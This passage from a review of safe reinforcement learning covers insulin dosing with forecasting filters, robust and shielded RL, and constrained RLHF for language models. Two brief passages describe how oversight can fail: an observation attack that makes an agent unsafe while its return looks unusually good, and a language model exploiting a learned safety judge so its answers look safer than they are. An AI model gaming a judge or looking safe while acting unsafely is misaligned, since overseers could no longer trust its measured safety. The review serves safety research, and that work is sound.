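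### What the diabetes study can't show

Neither the main table nor the appendices include an unconstrained baseline such as plain PPO or TRPO. The appendices give training settings for the same eight methods, results by diabetes type, and tests of running time and of patients who ignore advice. The study therefore shows that safety degrades on new patients, but not whether constrained training still leaves the agent safer than ordinary training would.

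How much the constraint in PPO-Lagrangian helps on new patients depends on how plain PPO performs on them, as two hypothetical results show. If plain PPO's time in range fell from 84 per cent on the training patient to 75 per cent on new patients, the constraint would have added almost nothing on new patients. If it fell from 80 to 55 per cent, the constraint would have added 20 percentage points on new patients, compared with 5 on the training patient.

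The robot benchmarks are a poor guide here because the reward already includes safety. At each step, the program forecasts the next two hours with and without the proposed action, and rewards the agent for the reduction in clinical risk. Plain PPO would therefore learn to avoid danger from the reward alone, unlike the unconstrained agents in Safety Gym. The simulator also blocks insulin when glucose is below 70 mg/dL and meals when it is above 200 mg/dL, for every agent. Both features could make the difference between constrained and unconstrained agents smaller than in the navigation tasks.

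### Checking actions against a forecast

As a remedy, Kwon and colleagues add an action filter that forecasts each patient's glucose and leaves the trained policy unchanged. The filter relies on a learned model, unlike the verified filters covered in the next section.

At each decision, the filter takes the few insulin doses that the policy rates most highly and pairs each with every possible meal size. For each pair, a neural network forecasts the next two hours of glucose by blending several candidate forecasts, with weights fitted to the patient's recent data. If a forecast drops below 80 mg/dL or rises above a threshold a little under 180, the filter lowers the probability of choosing that dose. Separate fixed rules discourage large doses when glucose is in range and call for sugar when it falls below 60.

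The filter makes unsafe actions unlikely without forbidding them. It adds a penalty of −5, −10 or −15 to the logarithm of an action's probability and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If the policy gives a dangerous dose a 90 per cent chance and a safe one 10 per cent, a penalty of −5 cuts the dangerous dose's probability to about 6 per cent, and −15 makes it negligible. If every pair on the shortlist looks dangerous, they all receive the same penalty, and probability can move to doses that the model never checked.

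The theorem behind the filter concerns low glucose. Let G be the true glucose level and Ĝ the forecast. The theorem assumes that, for any action, the forecast is never too high by more than ε during the two hours, with probability at least 1 − α:

$$\Pr\Big(\max_{\tau}\,\big(\hat G_\tau - G_\tau\big) \le \varepsilon\Big) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

If the filter passes only actions whose forecast Ĝ stays at or above 70 + ε, the true level G stays at or above 70 with the same probability, because G is at least Ĝ − ε whenever the assumption holds. The same argument works for high glucose with the signs reversed.

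The difficulty is in the assumption that the margin holds. The filter uses a margin of 10 mg/dL, which Kwon and colleagues justify as roughly twice the model's typical error of 4.4 mg/dL in their main accuracy test. But in a second test, the average error for each patient group ranged from 8 mg/dL for adults with type 2 diabetes to 30 mg/dL for children with type 1, and it exceeded the margin in five of the nine groups. These averages include forecasts that were too low, which do no harm here. However, the theorem requires the margin to hold at every moment of the two hours, which is stricter than requiring a small average error. Without a measured α for each group, we can't use the theorem to determine how safe any patient is.

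The guarantee also applies to one action at a time. If α is 5 per cent and the filter checks ten actions, the chance that it passes at least one dangerous action could be as high as 50 per cent. The predictive check also switches off between 60 and 80 mg/dL, because small errors there led to repeated, unnecessary corrections. The theorem therefore doesn't cover decisions made when glucose is just above the danger line or already slightly too low.

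### How much the filter helped

Whatever the gaps in the theory, the filter usually worked. For type 2 patients with a pump, it raised time in range by 14 points for PPO-Lagrangian, to 93 per cent, and by 13.5 points for CPO, to 95 per cent. Kwon and colleagues compared it with a simpler filter modelled on commercial insulin pumps, which reacts to current glucose, its trend and the insulin still active. These are the results for PPO-Lagrangian on type 1 patients:

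| Filter | Time in range | Risk index | Low-glucose events | High-glucose events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7% | 5.5 | 13.3% | 2.0% |
| Fixed rules | 73.2% | 9.4 | 3.5% | 14.2% |
| Forecast | 85.8% | 3.9 | 4.0% | 2.4% |

The fixed rules cut low-glucose events sharply but caused seven times as many high-glucose events, because they withheld insulin and forced meals without predicting the later effects. The forecasting filter cut low-glucose events almost as much, with hardly any increase in high ones.

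The gains of 13 to 14 points are the best results for two strong methods in one type of diabetes. Among type 1 patients, Kwon and colleagues report an average gain of 6.08 points, but the average over all eight methods in their table is 4.5. The reported figure roughly matches the table only without CUP and PCPO, which both got slightly worse. The filter can only reweight the policy's own proposals, so it did little for a policy as poor as PCPO's. For PCPO on type 2 patients without a pump, the fixed rules did better, with a time in range of 47 per cent against 45.

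Results for patients without a pump were less consistent. The filter raised TRPO-Lagrangian's time in range by only 0.7 points. It also made glucose more variable for TRPO-Lagrangian, PPO-Lagrangian and RCPO, which Kwon and colleagues attribute to emergency meals that push glucose up quickly. CRPO had the largest gain in this group, at 11.8 points, but its reported standard deviation is exactly zero on every measure. Three separate training runs are unlikely to produce identical results, so the figure may come from a single run.

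Patients don't always follow advice, but the main experiments assume they do. Kwon and colleagues also tested patients who accepted only 75 or 50 per cent of recommendations. Averaged over all types of diabetes, PPO-Lagrangian gained 5.6 points from the filter when patients accepted every recommendation and 5.0 points when they accepted half. Kwon and colleagues chose the penalty that gave the best time in range in these same tests, which somewhat favours the filter.

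Forecasting takes much more computation. For PPO-Lagrangian, the test runs took 434 seconds with the filter and 11 without it. The extra time matters little for a controller that acts every five minutes, but it could rule out the same design for a robot that must act many times a second.

Unlike a constraint, a filter adds a model of the patient and fresh data at test time, neither of which the policy had in training. A fair test of the constraint would apply the same filter to plain PPO. If filtered PPO did as well as filtered PPO-Lagrangian, the filter would be providing the safety on new patients and constrained training would be unnecessary.

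### False readings and hostile forces

The differences among Kwon's patients are not chosen to make the controller fail, whereas other research looks for the worst disturbance within a given size. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu and colleagues (2022) studied small changes to what the agent observes and found that an attack designed to raise the agent's reward can be an effective way to make it unsafe.

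An optimal constrained policy has the highest return of any policy within the limit, so if false observations make it earn even more, its new behaviour must be over the limit. Anyone monitoring only the return would see the agent doing unusually well. Liu and colleagues also proposed training against such attacks.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness*, studied forces that push on the system itself. Their constraint must hold at every step, and their method, DRAC, learns the set of states from which the agent can stay safe under any disturbance it might face. This set is smaller than the set that is safe without disturbances. For example, a cart moving at 2 metres per second that can brake at 1 metre per second squared needs 2 metres to stop. If a disturbance can push it forwards with half the braking force, it may need 4 metres, so starting 3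 metres from a wall is safe only without the disturbance.

DRAC finds these states by giving each combination of state x, action u and disturbance a a safety value. Let h(x) measure how far the state is inside the safe region, with negative values outside it, and let x′ be the next state. The value satisfies

$$Q(x,u,a) = \min\Big\{h(x),\ \max_{u'}\min_{a'} Q(x',u',a')\Big\}.$$

This is the smallest margin the agent will ever have if it acts as safely as possible against the worst disturbance. DRAC trains one policy to maximise this value and another to earn reward using only actions that keep it non-negative. Two simulated adversaries train alongside them, one to break the constraint and the other to reduce the reward.

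Li and colleagues tested DRAC on a cart balancing a pole, a racing car and a two-legged walker, with five seeds. SAC-Lagrangian and RAC, a constrained method that assumes no disturbances, stayed safe without an attack but not under either attack. DRAC stayed safe in all conditions and earned more reward than either, even without an attack. Ordinary SAC with a bonus for staying safe violated the constraint heavily in all conditions.

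DRAC had an advantage in this test because both attackers came from its own training, while SAC-Lagrangian was not trained against either. A new attacker trained against the finished DRAC policy might find weaknesses that these two missed. The result shows that constrained training in undisturbed conditions doesn't provide robustness, but it is weaker evidence of how robust DRAC is.

*Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh, 2026) adds guarantees for learning when the environment is unknown. Its example is a car merging into a busy lane, where other drivers react to what the car does. A driver who blocks the lane slows the car down, while one who speeds up alongside it may cause a crash. The worst opponent for return may therefore differ from the worst opponent for safety. This breaks the usual Lagrangian argument,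 because it relies on a single opponent for the combined score of return and safety.

Their algorithm, RHC-UCRL, uses a large fixed penalty that applies only above the limit. Written with a cost, it solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\bar\pi}\ \big[\,J_R - \lambda \max(0,\ J_C - d)\,\big],$$

where π̄ is the opponent's policy. They prove that the strong sum of violations grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The proof assumes smooth dynamics and a learned model whose stated uncertainty reliably covers its errors. The matching bound on lost return contains a factor C^H, where H is the episode length and C is a constant above 1 that depends on how sharply the dynamics and policies can change. If C is 2 and an episode lasts 50 steps, that factor alone is about 10^15.

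DRAC trained against an explicit adversary three years before Ganguly and colleagues did, though it applied its safety constraint to every step instead of to a cumulative total. That is hard to reconcile with their belief that they are the first to study safety constraints under such an adversary. Their clearer contribution is the bound on violations during learning.

### Moving to a new task or a real machine

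When conditions change permanently, training the policy further can erase the safe behaviour it already had. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) prevents this by limiting how far each parameter of the network can move. An engineer first lists the actions that could lead directly to an unsafe state in the original task. The program then computes a range for every parameter such that any network within those ranges still ranks a safe action highest wherever an unsafe one is available. During further training with PPO, it clips the parameters back into those ranges after every update.

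On two small grid worlds, they report that this method adapted well while staying safe on the original task. Agents trained with methods that only discourage large parameter changes stopped following the safety constraints, because a strong enough reward can outweigh the discouragement. The guarantee covers only the original task. In Frozen Lake, one of the two test environments, the agent has to avoid holes in the ice. If the new task has a hole in a different place, the list of unsafe actions doesn't include it, and a certified policy may step into it. The guarantee also holds only if the agent always takes its preferred action, so it doesn't cover random exploration during the new training.

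In *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zubia and colleagues (2025) train an agent in a controlled environment, where violations do no harm, and make it robust there before moving it to a new environment with different dynamics. Their guarantee covers the new environment, under assumptions about how it relates to the old one. This is closer to what a robot's owner needs, since an untested policy can do the most damage when it first runs on a real machine.

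Tests on real hardware are much rarer than tests in simulation. Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Legged Locomotion*, compared several constrained methods and ran the trained controllers on a physical robot. They treated the robot's physical limits as constraints instead of adding them to the reward, and reported that the controllers transferred successfully with fewer operational errors. This supports using constraints to keep a robot within its mechanical limits. Avoiding people or obstacles is a harder test because it also depends on how well the robot perceives its surroundings.

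### Which studies include an unconstrained agent?

An experiment can show whether constrained training still helps after a shift only if it tests both constrained and unconstrained agents in the original and changed conditions. Ganguly and colleagues come closest to this design. They compare RHC-UCRL with RH-UCRL, the unconstrained algorithm it extends, and report that RHC-UCRL stayed within its constraint almost throughout while RH-UCRL did not. However, both algorithms train against an adversary, so the result concerns adding constraints to an already robust agent and doesn't apply directly to PPO-Lagrangian and PPO.

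Li and colleagues tested constrained agents and SAC with a safety bonus, a form of penalised baseline, under the same attacks. They included no agent trained on the task reward alone. The SAC agent was also unsafe before the attacks, so its results can't show how a competent penalised agent would perform under them. Anisimov and colleagues compare ways of updating a policy that is already safe, which is a different question from whether safe methods outperform unconstrained baselines. Lee and colleagues report fewer errors, which implies a comparison with controllers trained without the constraints, but only on mechanical limits.

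The diabetes simulator would be a good place to run the missing experiment, since its code is public and the test patients already exist. Kwon and colleagues' design has eight methods, nine groups and three seeds, for a total of 216 training runs. Adding plain PPO and TRPO would take another 54, plus the same small learning-rate search the other methods received.

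## Do verified action filters keep their guarantee, and what do they cost?

A verified action filter, which many papers call a shield, relies on a model whose error bounds an engineer sets in advance. As long as those bounds hold, the agent never enters an unsafe state during or after training, whichever learning algorithm proposes its actions. The glucose filter in the diabetes study relied instead on a learned forecast with no reliable bound on its errors.

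### How checking one action protects every later step

Suppose a robot drives along a corridor and must stay within 6 cm of the centre line. Its position x is its distance from the line in centimetres, with negative values on the left. At each step it chooses a sideways move a between −10 and 10, and its wheels slip by an unknown amount w:

$$x' = x + a + w, \qquad |w| \le 1.$$

The bound on w makes the model conservative, because it covers every slip of up to 1 cm in either direction. The filter passes an action if the robot would stay within bounds even with the worst slip:

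$$|x + a| + 1 \le 6.$$

From the centre line, the filter passes any move of up to 5 cm either way.

A system can be in a safe state but no longer able to avoid danger, like the speeding car described earlier. The filter therefore needs a robust control invariant set, which is a set of states from which some action always keeps the system inside the set, whatever the disturbance. In the corridor, this set is the whole strip from −6 to 6, since the robot can always steer back to within 1 cm of the line.

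Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, treat an action as verified if every state it could lead to is safe and has at least one verified action. The guarantee follows by induction. If the robot starts in a state with a verified action and takes only verified actions, every later state is safe and also has a verified action.

The guarantee holds only if the model covers everything the real system can do. If the wheels slip by 3 cm, a verified 5 cm move may leave the robot 8 cm from the line. Engineers can check a model against recordings of the real system, but those contain only the slips that have already happened. The sensors must also measure the state to within a known error. In traffic, where no model can rule out every collision, researchers often weaken the requirement to exclude unavoidable collisions that other drivers cause.

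A wider bound on the slip protects against larger slips but leaves the robot fewer actions. If the filter allows for 5 cm of slip, every move has to aim within 1 cm of the line. If it allows for more than 6 cm, no action passes. Approximations in the analysis can have the same effect. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), several settings of the approximation classed the starting state as unsafe.

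### Replacement, projection and masking

Krasowski and colleagues classify verified filters by how they handle unsafe actions. Suppose the robot is on the centre line and its policy proposes a move of 8 cm, but only moves from −5 to 5 cm are verified as safe.

Action replacement swaps the proposed action for a verified one, chosen either at random or by a fail-safe controller. Action projection picks the verified action closest to the proposed one. Action masking prevents the policy from choosing unverified actions. If the policy chooses from a short list, masking sets the probability of each unverified action to zero and rescales the other probabilities. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues scale the full range of actions down to the verified range, which in this case halves every move.

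| Method | Policy proposes 8 | Policy proposes 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement, random | Any move from −5 to 5 | 4 |
| Replacement, fail-safe | 0 (stay on the line) | 4 |
| Projection | 5 | 4 |
| Masking, continuous | 4 | 2 |

All four are equally safe, but they produce different training data. If an untrained policy outputs moves spread evenly between −10 and 10, and the verified range is −5 to 5, projection changes a quarter of the moves to exactly 5 and another quarter to exactly −5. Random replacement and masking spread the moves evenly over the verified range.

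Continuous masking can also discard many safe actions, because in this version the verified range it uses must have the same centre as the full range. When the robot is 3 cm to the right of the line, the verified moves run from −8 to 2, but masking can use only those from −2 to 2. Krasowski and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits only certain environments.

### A benchmark on a pendulum and a drone

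Krasowski and colleagues tested all three methods on balancing a pendulum upright and on holding a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, at a fixed point in a vertical plane despite small random disturbances. They used five learning algorithms with ten seeds each: TD3, SAC, PPO with continuous actions, PPO with a list of actions, and DQN, which estimates the value of each action in a list. The baseline was the same algorithm without a filter.

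No filtered agent violated the safety requirement. This confirms that the software implements the theory correctly, but it doesn't test the model, because the simulator drew the drone's disturbances from the same bounded range that the filter assumed.

The table shows results for policies trained on the quadrotor with four of the algorithms. Rewards closer to zero are better, and the brackets show the share of steps in which the filter changed the action. The violation rate appears to be the share of steps outside the safe region, since it barely varied between test episodes.

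| Algorithm | Reward, no filter | Violation rate, no filter | Reward, random replacement | Reward, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.86 | 94% | −0.39 (23%) | −0.31 (47%) |
| PPO, list of actions | −0.11 | 0% | −0.13 (2%) | −0.34 (46%) |
| TD3 | −0.90 | 95% | −0.19 (12%) | −0.25 (26%) |
| SAC | −0.88 | 96% | −0.15 (5%) | −0.20 (52%) |

How much the filter improved safety after training depended on the baseline. Three of the unfiltered agents were unsafe almost all the time, while PPO choosing from a list of actions had no violations. On the pendulum, none of the trained baselines violated the requirement, so the filter did not make the final policies safer.

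The three unsafe agents earned very low rewards, which suggests that they never learned to hover. A drone that hovers well already stays in the middle of the safe region, so a filter would probably add less to a competent controller than to these agents. PPO with a list of actions is a better test because it learned the task without a filter. Its reward matched that of the best filtered version of PPO and was higher than that of all the others.

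The filters' advantage is clearer during training. Krasowski and colleagues report that the baselines in both tasks kept violating the requirement even after learning had converged. Some of these baselines had no violations in the final tests, perhaps because random exploration had caused the earlier ones. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result in a grid world with lava, where an unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept violating the constraint throughout training. Such violations would matter a great deal for a drone learning in the real world.

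Krasowski and colleagues conclude that replacement performed best on average. Its reward averaged 0.06 higher than projection's across the four algorithms in the table, although projection did better with continuous PPO. Masking was the best of the three methods with TD3 (−0.16) and the worst with continuous PPO (−0.43). Projection also tends to leave the system near the edge of the safe set, where few verified actions remain, and small numerical errors can prevent it from finding a solution, so it needs a backup.

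They also found that subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervened helped. For PPO choosing from a list of actions, the penalty cut projection's intervention rate from 46 to 2 per cent and raised the reward from −0.34 to −0.24. It made little difference with TD3 and SAC. The penalty can also backfire if the agent learns to avoid interventions even when doing so makes it worse at the task.

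The algorithm can learn from either the action it proposed or the one the filter carried out. With PPO and random replacement, learning from the executed action led to policies that the filter corrected in more than 80 per cent of steps. PPO assumes that its training data come from its current policy, and replaced actions break that assumption.

### Why projection weakens the learning signal

In the corridor, projection turns proposals of 6, 8 and 10 into the same move of 5, with the same consequences and reward. If the best move is 2, the policy should lower its proposal, but lowering it from 8 to 7 has no effect that the agent can measure. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing. When an action has several components, the agent loses information about how far its proposal lies beyond the boundary but can still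 learn which point on the boundary is best.

The effect depends on where the programmer puts the filter. If the filter is in the environment, the learning algorithm stays unchanged. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the return that follows each proposal. A perfect critic would give proposals of 6, 8 and 10 the same value, leaving no slope for the policy to follow, but a real critic's errors may leave enough slope for learning to continue.

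With the filter in the policy, projection becomes the last layer of the policy network, and the program differentiates through it. For a policy π with parameters θ that always chooses the same action in a given state, the update follows

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \pi(s)\ \nabla_a \Phi(s,a)\ \nabla_{\tilde a}\, Q(s,\tilde a)\big], \qquad \tilde a = \Phi(s,a),$$

where Φ is the projection and Q is the critic's prediction. In the corridor, Φ stays at 5 for every proposal above 5, so its slope is zero and the whole product vanishes. The critic's errors can't help here, because they are multiplied by zero as well.

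Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same in both designs. For some algorithms, the training updates are identical too. A2C is one of them because it never differentiates through the filter. It samples actions from a learned distribution, and its critic estimates the value of states rather than actions.

The filter's position does matter for TD3, whose policy always picks the same action in a given state. Markgraf and colleagues tested TD3 with the filter in the environment and with it in the policy, using seven training runs each. The tasks were a pendulum, a quadrotor, navigation around obstacles, and controlling indoor temperature while saving electricity. TD3 did clearly better with the filter in the environment on every task except the pendulum, where the two designs performed similarly. Several runs with the filter in the policy failed to converge.

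A penalty that grows with the size of the correction restores some of the missing signal. If the penalty is the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions, and the filter executes 5, a proposal of 8 receives a penalty of 9 and a proposal of 7 receives a penalty of 4, so training favours proposals closer to the safe range. According to Markgraf and colleagues, quadrotor hardware tests in *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) confirmed that such proportional penalties often work better than a fixed penalty or none.

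When the filter is part of the environment, the programmer can subtract the penalty from the reward. When it is part of the policy, the programmer can add the penalty directly to the training objective. This moves the proposed action to the boundary at 5 but no further, because the penalty is zero from there on. Markgraf and colleagues propose training an extra critic to predict future penalties, which can also move the policy away from the boundary if staying there leads to more corrections later.

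With these remedies, at least one version with the filter in the policy matched or beat the penalised environment version on all four tasks with TD3. However, the policy versions took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. They also had a slight advantage in the comparison, because they had two remedies with four penalty weights each, while the environment version had one remedy with four weights. Putting the filter in the environment and adding a penalty is therefore a sensible default, although the penalty slightly reduced A2C's return on the navigation task, where the shortest route runs close to the obstacles.

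Aliasing can't fully explain why projection did worse than random replacement in the earlier benchmark. With random replacement, every unsafe proposal in a given state has the same expected outcome, so the agent has even less information than under projection about how to correct its proposals. But a random substitute is usually worse than the action a trained policy would choose, which may discourage the agent from proposing unsafe actions.

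### What happens when the filter is removed?

A policy can look perfectly safe with a filter and still propose unsafe actions. In the quadrotor benchmark, the filter changed 52 per cent of the actions that SAC proposed after training with projection. Krasowski and colleagues didn't test these policies without the filter, but an experiment with a computer game did test policies with the filter removed.

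Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play a two-player version of Snake, in which a snake collects apples and must avoid crashing into its opponent or itself. Before each turn, the shield calculates the risk of a collision over a limited number of future steps and blocks turns that are too risky. Its guarantee is weaker than the inductive one because it can miss danger beyond the last step it considers. The table shows how many of 1,000 games each agent won after training with rewards that encouraged it to cut off its opponent.

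| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, with a penalty for each blocked turn | 776 | 919 |
| Loose shield, with a penalty for each blocked turn | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, the four agents performed about equally well, and a gap of 19 wins could be due to chance. With it off, every agent trained with a shield did worse than the one trained without one. The shield had kept them from crashing, so they had never learned to avoid crashes themselves.

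Penalising blocked turns reduced the problem but didn't solve it. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty falls on turns that might lead to a crash several steps later, which makes it harder to learn what causes the crash. They don't report how much results varied between training runs, so the order of the three shield-trained agents is uncertain. In a second experiment, with rewards that encouraged cautious play, the agent trained without a shield again did better.

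*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) proposes phasing out the shield by applying it with a probability that falls over time. The agent can then learn to avoid unsafe actions by taking some and being penalized, so this works only where violations are tolerable. *Safety Filtering While Training* also warns that agents may come to depend on a filter, but regards this as harmless if the filter stays on after training.

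A filter can also be added after training instead of before it. In the Snake experiment above, this worked about as well as training behind the shield. With a simpler learning algorithm, however, Könighofer and colleagues found that the agent trained behind the shield won 96 of 100 games, while the agent trained without it won 54, even though both played with the shield on. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* gives a likely reason, which is that an agent trained without a shield may learn a strategy that depends on unsafe actions and works badly once the shield blocks them. Adding the filter only after training also leaves the agent free to take unsafe actions during training.

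### The price of the guarantee

In theory, training behind a filter need not reduce the final return. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent trained behind a filter can converge to the best policy that satisfies the safety requirement, provided the filter prevents every violation and otherwise restricts the agent as little as possible. The agent doesn't need information about the filter or a safety term in its reward.

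Real filters usually restrict the agent more than that. If the corridor robot's wheels never slip by more than 0.5 cm, moves of up to 5.5 cm from the centre line are safe, but a filter that allows for 1 cm of slip blocks any move over 5 cm. The theorem also covers only what the agent eventually learns, not how quickly, which may be why penalties for interventions helped in the experiments even though the theory doesn't require them.

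Computing the safe set is often the largest obstacle. Krasowski and colleagues note that one standard method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, becomes infeasible for systems with more than four state variables. Their own method worked for the quadrotor, which has six, but one part of it would require too much computation for much larger systems. In Snake, the shield could look 17 steps ahead in under a second, but computation time grew exponentially with the number of steps.

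Two recent papers avoid this calculation by learning the filter. *FAITH* (2026) trains one for systems with many state variables and lets the task policy adapt to its interventions. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses a learned filter for robots that compete against each other, and calls it critical to use the same filter in training and deployment. Both filters use a network to predict whether an action is safe. A wrong prediction can let an unsafe action through, so the inductive proof no longer applies.

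A verified filter gives a much stronger guarantee than any of the constrained methods, but only where engineers can bound the system's behaviour reliably, and tightly enough that the filter still allows useful actions. They can often do this for a pendulum or a small drone, but it is much harder for a crowd of pedestrians or for a patient whose response to insulin the controller can't observe.

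## Do language models trained with safety constraints show the same pattern?

No simple program can count a language model's harmful answers the way a simulator counts the steps a robot spends in a hazard. Researchers usually train a second network to evaluate the answers, so their results depend on how accurate that network is.

Many chatbots learn partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. A network called the reward model learns to predict these choices by scoring each answer, and an algorithm such as PPO then trains the language model to write answers that score highly. A penalty on the KL divergence keeps the language model close to its starting point.

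People who rate answers with a single score must weigh helpfulness against harm. If someone asks how to commit a crime, a refusal is harmless but unhelpful, and a full answer is the opposite. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) instead asked crowdworkers to rank answers separately on each quality. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harm rankings, which turns the problem into a CMDP.

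| Part of the CMDP | Robot in the Goal task | Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| State | Sensor readings | The prompt and the text written so far |
| Action | Turn or push | The next word or part of a word |
| Episode | 1,000 steps | One answer |
| Return | Total reward for reaching goals | The reward model's score for the answer |
| Cost | Number of unsafe steps | The cost model's score for the answer |
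| Expected cost | Average over layouts and episodes | Average over prompts and answers |
| Cost limit | 25 | Zero, or lower for extra caution |

The cost model C learns from comparisons through

$$\Pr(\text{A is more harmful than B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(C_A - C_B)}}.$$

A gap of 2 between two answers' scores corresponds to an 88 per cent probability that the higher-scoring answer is judged more harmful. Comparisons alone can't locate the boundary between harmless and harmful, because adding 10 to every score leaves all the gaps unchanged. Crowdworkers therefore also labelled each answer safe or unsafe. Training pushes the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it.

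Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to every prompt to have a cost of at most zero. They considered this too difficult for reinforcement learning and limited the average cost over prompts and answers instead. Training then works like PPO-Lagrangian, with the language model as the policy. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) gives the same reason for limiting the average cost.

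### Comparisons with ordinary training

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds. Before the second and third rounds, they searched for prompts that still produced harmful answers and added them to the training set. Crowdworkers judged 53.08 per cent of the original model's answers harmful, compared with 2.45 per cent of the final model's. The final model was also more helpful. But the original model had no reinforcement learning, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the constraint from the effect of the extra training.

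A second experiment did include ordinary RLHF. Crowdworkers gave one overall preference for each pair of first-round answers, and Dai and colleagues trained a model on these preferences with PPO. As judged by GPT-4, the model became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. This isn't a matched baseline, because the two methods used different labels as well as different training objectives.

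The Safe RLHF paper's test of fixed penalties is closer to a fair comparison. It used seven weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 and below or 5 and above improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than Safe RLHF, as judged by GPT-4. No weights between 2 and 5 were tested, so a finer search might have narrowed the gap; in the power-plant study, fixed penalties came close to the learned multiplier.

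More recently, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) compared PPO trained on the reward alone with Safe RLHF and the paper's own method, PbCRL. A win rate is the share of comparisons in which a model beat the version from before reinforcement learning.

| Method | Helpfulness win rate | Harmlessness win rate | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
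| PPO, reward only | 72.5% | 60.7% | −0.57 |
| Safe RLHF | 79.4% | 76.5% | −2.97 |
| PbCRL | 80.7% | 82.1% | −3.03 |

Safe RLHF was both less harmful and more helpful than reward-only PPO. Constrained methods were also safer in the robot tasks, but they usually lost return. One possible reason for the difference is that the robot benchmarks measure the same return that the algorithm maximises, whereas reward-only PPO maximises the reward model's score, which may not match which response wins a comparison. Confirming a seven-point gap would take several training runs per method.

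A limit on mean cost can also be a weak safety requirement. Reward-only PPO had a mean cost below zero, so it would have met a limit of zero without any constraint. PbCRL and Safe RLHF had almost the same mean cost, but their harmlessness win rates differed by more than five points.

Li, Ruan and Geng argue that a cost model trained on comparisons underestimates the average cost, because its scores are too symmetric while real costs include a few very large values. Their method, PbCRL, therefore trains the cost model to score unsafe answers above a margin δ instead of just above zero. With δ = 2, an unsafe answer with a score of 1 has a training loss of 1.31 instead of 0.31. They prove that this gives the scores a heavier upper tail, but not that the tail matches that of the real costs.

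### When harmless answers offset harmful ones

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, object to averaging costs across answers. Suppose a model gives two answers with costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero even though the second answer is harmful. They call this "safety compensation". The same cancellation weakens guarantees in control tasks, but it can be larger in language models. A robot's cost can't fall below zero, so with a limit of 25, a perfectly safe episode can offset at most 25 units of excess. A very cautious answer can have a large negative cost and offset much more.

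Their method, RePO, replaces each cost with max(0, C), so the two answers contribute 0 and 5. After each batch B of answers, the penalty weight follows

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \min\Big(\lambda_{\max},\ \lambda_t + \frac{\alpha}{|B|}\sum_{(x,y)\in B}\max\big(0,\ C(x,y)\big)\Big),$$

where x is a prompt, y is the answer and α is a step size. The weight never falls, as in the power-plant controller. Harmless answers train the model only to be more helpful. For harmful answers, the program combines reward and cost in the ratio 1 to λ, so at λ = 3 cost makes up three quarters of the objective.

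The experiments compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which trains directly on preference pairs and handles helpfulness and safety in separate steps. The helpfulness column shows the change in the reward model's average score.

| Starting model and method | Helpfulness | Mean cost | Harmless, cost model | Harmless, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before training | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
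| Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, before training | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

Safe RLHF's result on Llama3.2-3B illustrates the criticism. The answers had a mean cost far below zero, but the cost model still classed 23 per cent of them as harmful. RePO reduced that share to 9 per cent without losing helpfulness.

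Both safety judges are learned models, and the cost model also supplied RePO's training signal. A language model can learn to exploit such a judge's mistakes, which would make its answers look safer than they are. GPT-4 rated far fewer answers harmless than the cost model did, although it mostly saw different prompts. It still ranked RePO first for both starting models, so RePO's advantage is less likely to come only from exploiting the cost model.

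The table includes no model trained on the reward alone, so it can't show what either constraint adds to ordinary RLHF. Peng and colleagues treat the comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of the rectified cost by itself, but RePO also changes the rule for λ, and for Alpaca-7B they compared it with a Safe RLHF model that another team had trained and released.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later methods that change the constraint in other ways. RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, and HC-RLHF requires safety with high confidence. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), which introduced HC-RLHF, scores test answers with reward and cost models that its own researchers trained.

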